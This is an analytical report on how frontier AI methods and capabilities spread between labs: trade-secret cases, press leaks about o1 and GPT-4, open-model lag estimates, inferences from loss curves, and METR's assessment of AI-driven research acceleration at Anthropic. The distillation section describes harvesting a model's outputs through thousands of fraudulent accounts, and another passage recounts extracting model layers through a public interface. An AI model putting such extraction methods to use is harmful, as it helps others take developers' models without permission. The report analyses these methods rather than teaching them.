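California courts won't enforce most agreements that stop someone from joining a competitor, so AI companies there rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. This can include the results of failed experiments. A company can sue a former employee who takes such information, and a new employer that knowingly acquires or uses it. But the Act doesn't let a court bar people from a job merely because of what they know.

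Britain allows noncompete agreements if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some of its British staff from working for competitors for up to a year. By then, some of what a researcher knows will be out of date.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI filed a trade-secret lawsuit against a former engineer who planned to join OpenAI, alleging that the engineer had copied confidential files. A judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

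The following month xAI sued OpenAI itself. According to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, xAI accused two former employees of stealing source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but did not say that the recruiter had told them to. An amended complaint described a "coordinated pattern" of misappropriation, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden reports in *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*.

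Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets case against OpenAI in February 2026. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). She dismissed the case again on 15 June and did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again. She reasoned that asking new employees to talk about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal trade secrets (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

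The case never reached the stage where a court would examine evidence, so it doesn't settle whether any of xAI's methods reached OpenAI. It suggests that an employer will find it hard to hold a rival responsible for what former staff say in conversation. Unlike copied files, advice to skip a certain experiment usually leaves no record.

### Press reports on o1 and GPT-4

Reports about OpenAI's reasoning work began ten months before it released o1. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems when given vast computing resources, and that some staff thought it might be a breakthrough. In July 2024, it reported that the project was now called Strawberry and involved a form of post-training similar to STaR, a published Stanford method in which a model trains on its own reasoning when that reasoning leads to a correct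 answer.

Detailed reports about GPT-4's design appeared in 2023. In June, the programmer George Hotz said that GPT-4 consisted of eight networks with 220 billion parameters each. In July, SemiAnalysis described it as a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which about 280 billion were active for each token. SemiAnalysis also reported that the model was trained on about 13 trillion tokens.

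| Report before confirmation | What became known later |
|---|---|
| Q* solves mathematics problems with a lot of compute | o1's accuracy rose with more compute, both in training and in answering |
| Strawberry improves reasoning through post-training | OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning |
| The method resembles STaR | OpenAI has not published the recipe |
| Strawberry will browse the web for "deep research" | Not part of o1's preview; OpenAI released a product called Deep Research in February 2025 |
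| GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters | OpenAI has not confirmed it; Nvidia's chief executive used the same figure for an OpenAI model in 2024 |
| GPT-4 has 100 trillion parameters (a rumour before its release) | Altman denied it |

The o1 reports were right about the project's existence and aim, but gave rivals little help in reproducing it. Many people guessed from the name that Q* combined Q-learning, an older form of reinforcement learning, with a search algorithm called A*. OpenAI's public account of o1 mentions no such search, and DeepSeek later listed a form of tree search among the approaches that had failed for R1, so a company that had based its research on the name would probably have wasted its money.

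Detailed leaks can be checked for consistency. The formula 6ND, with 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. SemiAnalysis also reported that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their peak speed, which gives nearly the same total. This agreement makes it unlikely that someone carelessly invented the figures, but they could have calculated one set from the other. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is only weak confirmation if its estimate relies on the same leaked details.

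Repeated reports add evidence only if their sources are independent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a method, and that a press report is four times as likely to appear if the company has it as if it doesn't. One report raises the probability to 50%. A second, equally reliable report from an independent source raises it to 80%, but if the second reporter relied on the first, the probability stays at 50%.

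A report based on an internal document also deserves more weight than one based on party conversation, and a report's description of a project's aim deserves more trust than its description of the mechanism. Famous leaks make leaks in general look more reliable than they are, because people forget most of the rumours that came to nothing.

### Reconstructing a method from little information

Sometimes a competitor can get fairly close to matching a new system from only a rough description. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, before DeepMind published its paper. The team knew the broad outline of the architecture but not the details or the training techniques. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

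He has also heard that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. This is hearsay, and even if it is true, Anthropic may already have been working on something similar.

A company that learns a rival's method still needs time and compute to make it work. Ho estimates that a company that instantly understood a rival's new model would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. He also finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy finished methods.

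### Training on another company's answers

Distillation copies a model's abilities without the method behind them. In its original form, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. A public interface normally provides only the finished text, so an outside company collects the teacher's answers to many prompts, keeps the good ones and trains its own model to produce them. The company can also use the teacher to grade answers or write new tasks for reinforcement learning.

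Distillation can require little text. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics test, against 79.8% for R1, but the version with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Ho thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, and by much more on a narrow one, though he calls the evidence patchy.

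Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write out the reasoning behind completed responses. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

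Judging by these numbers, the companies seem to have depended on Claude to very different degrees. Ho uses AI researcher Nathan Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax would have collected more than 100 billion tokens, which is plenty for post-training, and DeepSeek about 1.5 billion, less than half of what it used to distil R1. DeepSeek's share could have helped with particular skills, especially if it used Claude as a grader, but could hardly explain its general level of ability.

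Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and signs of the infrastructure used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic didn't publish this data, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it used the allegations to argue for export controls on chips. Two months later, the White House made a similar accusation against groups mainly in China, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*.

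Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation accounts for their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In 2025, DeepSeek responded to a similar suspicion involving OpenAI's models. It said its web data contained text written by those models, but that it had not deliberately added such text during the last stage of pre-training. That statement does not address Anthropic's later allegations about Claude.

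Companies can make distillation harder but probably can't stop it while they sell access. In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel guesses that a trillion tokens might be enough to copy most of a leading model's ability. At $25 per million tokens, they would cost $25 million. Hiding the model's reasoning gives limited protection, because a customer can ask for the reasoning in the answer itself. Patel also points out that the developer of a coding product built on someone else's model can record the final code each user accepts, then train a new model to produce that code directly. The new model's code may be better than the original model's first attempt.

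### How far behind the followers are

The time between a leading model and a follower that matches it gives a rough measure of how quickly abilities spread. Most estimates compare closed models with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI calculated the lag for January to May 2026 as follows:

1. For each day, find the open model with the highest ECI score so far.
2. Find the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open model.
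3. Count the days since then, and average the result over the whole period.

Open models lagged the leader by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Epoch AI treats an earlier leader as "not significantly better" if the open model beats it in at least 5% of simulated versions of the data. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the leader's, the lag rises to six months. Under the 5% rule, noisier scores make the lag look shorter because they make it harder to show that the leader is ahead. Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025.

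Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, based on an index from Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model appearing. A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than an average over every day.

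The choice of test matters even more. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and evaluators have matched it to closed models from five different points in time or on different skills. The evaluators include CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's results, and Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* gives Artificial Analysis's comparison.

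| Evaluation of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | A model from February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |

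The differences arise partly because developers train for well-known benchmarks. In *How far behind are open models?*, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared results on nine public and eight private benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. He suggests that Chinese labs "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that the practice is common across the industry, and that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on.

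Release dates also understate the gap when leaders hold finished models longer than followers do. Lambert thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic usually take months to release a finished model, while Z.ai probably takes days. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a follower finishes an equally good one in mid-August and releases it two weeks later. The release dates are four months apart, but the follower reached that level seven and a half months after the leader. The longer interval is a better measure of the leader's advantage. The shorter one is more relevant to the speed of distillation, because outsiders usually can't collect answers from a model before its release.

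Even when a lag in ability is measured correctly, the lag in methods may be different. A company could know everything its rivals know and still trail them because it has fewer chips.

### Does a short lag mean that data drives progress?

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses the four-month lag reported by Epoch AI as evidence that better data is the main source of progress. He argues that followers can easily copy data by distilling it through a public interface, but can't copy training tricks or small architecture changes that way. If those tricks and changes mattered most, he reasons, catching up would take longer.

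Some of the compute figures fit his argument. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI against GPT-5's 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about one-eleventh as much training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it should have fallen only about 1.6-fold in that time. Even at Ho's faster rate of 10-fold a year, it would have fallen 3-fold. Distillation could explain the rest of the reduction, although Epoch AI calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

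Training tricks also spread when researchers change jobs, and Meta's recovery shows that a company willing to pay enough can hire many such researchers at once. Chinese developers have gained less from this route, at least directly, because most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But the developers can read papers as well as anyone, and they often make the same discoveries themselves.

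Reasoning models are the hardest case for Patel's argument. DeepSeek published R1 about four months after o1, even though OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, the most useful data to copy. R1-Zero learned from automatically checked answers and needed no teacher model, so the method spread quickly with little help from distillation. It is less clear how much of the ability spread with it. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, open models had not matched o1 after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*.

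In his account of GLM-5.3, Lambert separates Patel's conclusion from the mechanism Patel proposes. Z.ai said it kept GLM-5.2's base model and only extended the post-training, with more tasks, simulated environments and compute. Lambert argues that a company can't simply distil such environments or the systems that run them. But he reports that American data companies have begun selling to Chinese labs, which may be buying many of the same environments as their American rivals. If so, data could be the main driver of progress and still spread quickly, because labs in both countries buy it from the same suppliers.

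A short lag is therefore weak evidence for Patel's view. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports that view more directly, because its controlled experiment measured the contribution of data without relying on how fast companies copy each other.

A better test would be whether followers fall further behind when a leader blocks distillation. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimated in November that the gap could grow to nine months. But the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies around the same time, which could also widen the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days is also inconclusive, since Moonshot had probably collected most of its training data before October.

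## Inferring an unpublished method from outside evidence

An outsider with no access to leaks or former staff can still infer what a developer probably changed from a model's price, speed, release timing and test results. This evidence rarely gives enough detail to reproduce the method. It may show that a company improved its pre-training, and roughly by how much, but not what it changed to do so.

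### The steps of an inference

1. Establish that something changed, by comparing the model with its developer's earlier trend on more than one measure.
2. Estimate how much of the gain extra compute would have brought under the old methods.
3. List the other possible causes, including late adoption of a known method and faults in the measurement.
4. Work out what each cause predicts, and look for places where the predictions differ.
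5. Assign a confidence to each claim separately.

Step 2 needs a curve that relates compute to capability while methods stay nearly constant. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, took one from Meta's Llama 3 family, eight text-only models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, released within eight months. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. The curve, extended to GPT-4.5, predicted scores equal to or slightly below the model's actual scores. The extra compute was therefore enough to explain most of the improvement, if OpenAI's models respond to compute as Meta's do.

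Late adoption is easy to overlook in step 3. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's faster capability growth from 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Capability growth in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, about two, in late 2025. This could be because Anthropic made the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI.

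For step 4, a test that should respond to one cause but not another is especially useful. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability when reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Better pre-training should have helped there too, so the steady trend suggests that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration on the other three.

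Confidence should fall as a claim gets more specific. An analyst might be 90% sure that a gain is real, 60% sure that a new method caused it if it is real, and 25% sure which method it was if there was one. The analyst should then be only about 14% sure of all three claims together.

### What outsiders can observe

A company's chips limit the size of its training runs. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, can do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The actual run may be much smaller, since companies also need chips for experiments. Experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

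Outside estimates can also be badly wrong. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people often overestimate the compute behind its models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Mythos Preview was one of them, Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ was at least ten times too high, and anyone who relied on it attributed too much of the model's jump in scores to compute.

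A model's price is a clue to its size. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on GPT-4.5, lists the model at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Prices 10 to 15 times higher suggest a much larger model, though companies also set prices according to demand. Speed is another clue, because a model with fewer active parameters can usually produce tokens faster. Newer chips also increase speed, but they would probably do so for several of the company's models at once.

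A developer normally fixes the tokenizer before pre-training starts, so a new tokenizer is good evidence that the developer pre-trained a new base model. Customers can check whether the tokenizer changed by sending the same text to the old and new models and comparing how many tokens the developer bills. An unchanged tokenizer is weak evidence either way, since developers often reuse a tokenizer for a new base model.

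Release timing helps show which models share a base. If a large pre-training run takes three or four months, two models released a few weeks apart probably came from the same run or overlapping ones. But release dates are a poor guide to when the work finished. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and points out that nobody outside the company can see when a training run starts.

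Staff sometimes reveal useful details in passing. The notes on GPT-4.5 quote OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said the company needed more compute than one cluster could supply, so it had to train across several. He also said the company was aiming for "another 10x jump", which supports the tenfold estimate.

Researchers have occasionally recovered design details directly. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the public interface for under $20.

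### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI trained each numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times more compute than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training compute to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at tasks such as coding and search.

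Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the roughly tenfold saving from reasoning training, the company could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a much smaller run.

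That explains why a smaller run was possible, but OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning takes longer on a larger model and needs more compute for experiments, and scaling up reinforcement learning also requires new training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been ahead at coding, and people had expected something called GPT-5 since late 2023.

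GPT-5's price, $10 per million output tokens at launch, also fits a smaller model.

The conclusion covers only the final training run. OpenAI's compute spending on research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total.

OpenAI's later disclosures support part of this account. In data it published in November 2026, the base model of GPT-5.2, GPT-5's successor, was still only about as good as GPT-4's and clearly worse than GPT-4.5's. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 came from a larger pre-training run that outsiders had missed. It is weaker evidence about total training compute, because it doesn't measure the amount of reinforcement learning.

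### OpenAI's loss series

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had held back from training. Code is much more predictable than prose. GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 is equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 to a choice among 2.1.

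The table combines some of these losses with AECI scores from Anthropic, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Pachocki proposes loss as a measure that companies could share. It summarises a model's general ability in one number, and it can be used to compare models that differ too much for any one benchmark. GPT-2 would score almost nothing on most current tests, and the tests of its day were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning, which separates progress in pre-training from later gains.

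The same property makes loss a poor measure of overall progress. From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the AECI. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan makes this argument in his reply to Pachocki, and Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

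Most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025 therefore does not show up in its loss series. Capability rose by about 24 AECI points a year between the releases of GPT-4o and o3, while the loss was flat, but by only about 17 a year between the releases of o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, a period that includes the steep fall in loss.

The irreducible part of this loss, called the floor, is also unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger improvements in ability as models approach the floor.

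Comparing companies is harder still. Developers use different test texts and tokenizers, and a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model more to predict in each one. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes this difference:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2).

A loss of 0.76 with four bytes per token comes to about 0.27 bits per byte. Converting to bits per byte corrects for differences in the tokenizer but not in the test text. Microsoft avoided both problems by testing MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's tokenizer. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the result as 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

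Pachocki wants companies to agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model and at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training. Loss would then also become a less reliable measure of progress.

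### Whether the bend is real

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the loss of each model in the series against its release date. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, leaving OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the acceleration as roughly 4-fold to 10-fold, and adds that the ECI did not speed up nearly as much.

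At most about six released models determine the steeper line, so its exact slope is uncertain. But the change in slope is too large to attribute to random variation between training runs. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have needed more than five years to get from GPT-4.5's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's, but it took 21 months.

A systematic error in the measurement is more plausible. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small.

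The published figures may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model would have about 5% higher loss per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 with GPT-4's tokenizer, so the improvement between the two models would be 0.05 instead of 0.006. The early line would then be steeper and the acceleration less than sevenfold. But the tokenizer change can't explain a steep fall that began two years later.

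The test set is small, but every model predicts the same text, so a few unusually hard files would raise all their losses and largely cancel out in comparisons. The greater concern is that the text is unrepresentative. If OpenAI put more code into the training data for its 2026 models, their loss on OpenAI's codebase would fall further than their loss on general text. Pachocki acknowledges a similar problem with GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose loss on code is a poor guide to their general ability because of what they trained on.

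Using release dates could also exaggerate the slope. If OpenAI had cut the time between finishing a base model and releasing it by four months during 2026, nine months of releases would represent 13 months of research, and the true rate after the break would be 0.108 a year instead of 0.156.

None of these errors seems large enough to remove the bend by itself, but several together could make it much gentler. Measuring the same series on general text in bits per byte, and dating each point by the end of pre-training, would address all three.

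### How much compute could explain

Suppose that each tenfold increase in pre-training compute lowers the loss by s. A fall of Δ is then equivalent to multiplying compute by

10^(Δ/s).

Loss fell by 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI has not published s, the fall in loss from a tenfold increase in compute, but it can be estimated very roughly from the older models. GPT-4 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, and its loss was 0.08 lower. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4, and its loss was 0.034 lower. If s is 0.08, OpenAI would have needed 27 times GPT-4.5's compute to reach Astra's loss with unchanged methods. If s is 0.034, it would have needed about 2,400 times as much.

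Even the smaller figure implies a run of more than 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the largest known run, so more compute alone is an unlikely explanation.

If Astra instead used ten times GPT-4.5's pre-training compute, better methods and data would have to supply the remaining factor, which is either 2.7 or about 240, depending on s. A tenfold increase is somewhat less than the industry's long-run growth would give over 21 months. Ordinary algorithmic progress, which halves the required compute every eight months, would supply a factor of about 6 in that time. OpenAI's pre-training would therefore have improved either more slowly than usual or much faster.

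OpenAI also improved its methods between the older models, which probably biases both values of s upward. Correcting for this would increase the share left for methods and data in 2026. The tokenizer change may have biased the lower value downward, and correcting for that would reduce the share. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the pre-training compute of GPT-4.5 and Astra, along with the losses of a few small models trained with the older method.

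### A backlog, a new method or automation

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the bend fits what people already knew about OpenAI. In gw's account, the company failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied the research accumulated in the meantime, and used chips it had acquired but not yet put into a larger run. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The date is close to METR's break. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra's base model, long enough for another large run. gw does not insist that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

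Some of the evidence for this reading predates the loss series. Brockman was promoting his company's work, but he spoke before OpenAI published the graph, so he wasn't trying to explain it. In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would probably return to larger training runs, because companies had kept adding chips while their runs grew slowly. However, OpenAI scaled up pre-training once during the supposed two-year failure, when it trained GPT-4.5.

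A backlog would make both of METR's slopes misleading measures of how quickly research was advancing. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.149 over 44 months, or about 0.041 a year. That is nearly twice the rate before the break and about a quarter of the rate after it. Once OpenAI had used up the backlog, the fall should slow to roughly this average.

The backlog explanation allows for new methods, since two years of research would presumably include some. Its predictions for 2027 differ from those of a sudden discovery. OpenAI's unreleased model is not yet enough to tell which explanation is right. Its loss is 0.029 lower than Astra's, a gap that would take about two months to open at METR's faster rate and almost nine months at the long-run average. The time between the two pre-training runs would show which rate is closer.

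Anthropic's losses are in different units from OpenAI's, but the shapes of the two curves can still be compared. The figures 机器之心 gives for Anthropic's announced models fall much more steadily than its description of a sharp downward turn in 2026 suggests. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 0.018 a year, and from 0.250 for Mythos Preview to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, about 0.022 a year. Replacing Fable 5.2 with Anthropic's unreleased model from November, at 0.225, raises the later rate to 0.043, a little over twice the early one. This is well short of OpenAI's sevenfold change, so the main cause of that change was probably specific to OpenAI. A stalled programme that recovered would fit well, as would a secret method that Anthropic lacked.

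Microsoft's MAI-2 Base came close to GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it somewhat less likely, at least for the first part of the fall, that OpenAI used a method only it knew. This is weak evidence because Microsoft has long had licensed access to OpenAI's technology.

AI systems that speed up research are another possible explanation. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. The timing supports Pachocki's view, because models released around the break depended on research from 2025, when agents were weaker still. Automation could have contributed more to the unreleased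 November model.

The table's last column gives a rough judgement of the chance that each cause explains at least a quarter of the bend. Several causes can each explain that much, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

| Hypothesis | What it predicts | Evidence so far | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger training runs | Models trained by the old method would reach much of the new loss with the same compute | Chip supplies had grown faster than training runs; compute figures are missing | 75% |
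| A backlog of research released at once | The loss falls more slowly in 2027; other companies show no bend as sharp | Brockman's remark, the date of Spud and Anthropic's steadier curve | 70% |
| More or better code in the training data | The loss on general text bends much less | The only published series uses code | 40% |
| One major new pre-training method | Most of the gain disappears when OpenAI removes that method and trains again | No ablation published; Microsoft's result counts slightly against it | 30% |
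| A fault in the measurement | The bend shrinks in bits per byte or when dated by the end of pre-training | The tokenizer changed and the test set is small, but neither easily explains a break in 2026 | 20% |
| AI systems speeding up research | The fall continues or steepens as agents improve, and other companies' losses bend too | Agents were weak before the break; OpenAI credits them with a smaller part | 15% |

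## What company disclosures and outside assessments reveal

A developer's own records could settle many questions that outsiders can answer only by guessing. The company knows how much compute each model took, how well its unreleased models perform and how much each new method saved in tests. In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers examine such records, and OpenAI published statistics about its research.

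### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

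Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data it received. Anthropic provided historical figures for algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute in many areas, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also shared headcounts and records of which staff had contributed to which advances. METR interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's own scores.

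METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Training compute kept growing and improving the models, but its growth did not speed up. The extra progress must therefore have come from better methods, data or engineering, or from training that suited the benchmarks better. METR's statement covers only training compute, so Anthropic may also have found methods faster because it had more compute for experiments.

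METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is a smaller share of total progress. For example, if the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.8. That would be 40% of current progress, and without AI the rate would be 1.2.

The 80% figure is much less certain than the AECI trend. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

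### How unreleased models changed the estimate

Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

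The internal models help to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Anthropic's earlier trend was about 13.6 AECI points a year. A one-off gain of 6 points and a doubling of that trend would lead to the same score after about five months, but after a year the doubling would lead to a score 7.6 points higher. The released models alone could still be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out, while Brinsa says only that they make a lasting change look more plausible.

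METR could date unreleased models by the day most employees got access. It would then need to date released models the same way, or recent progress would look faster than it was.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
| METR's main analysis, with newer unreleased models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4× |
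| METR, other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
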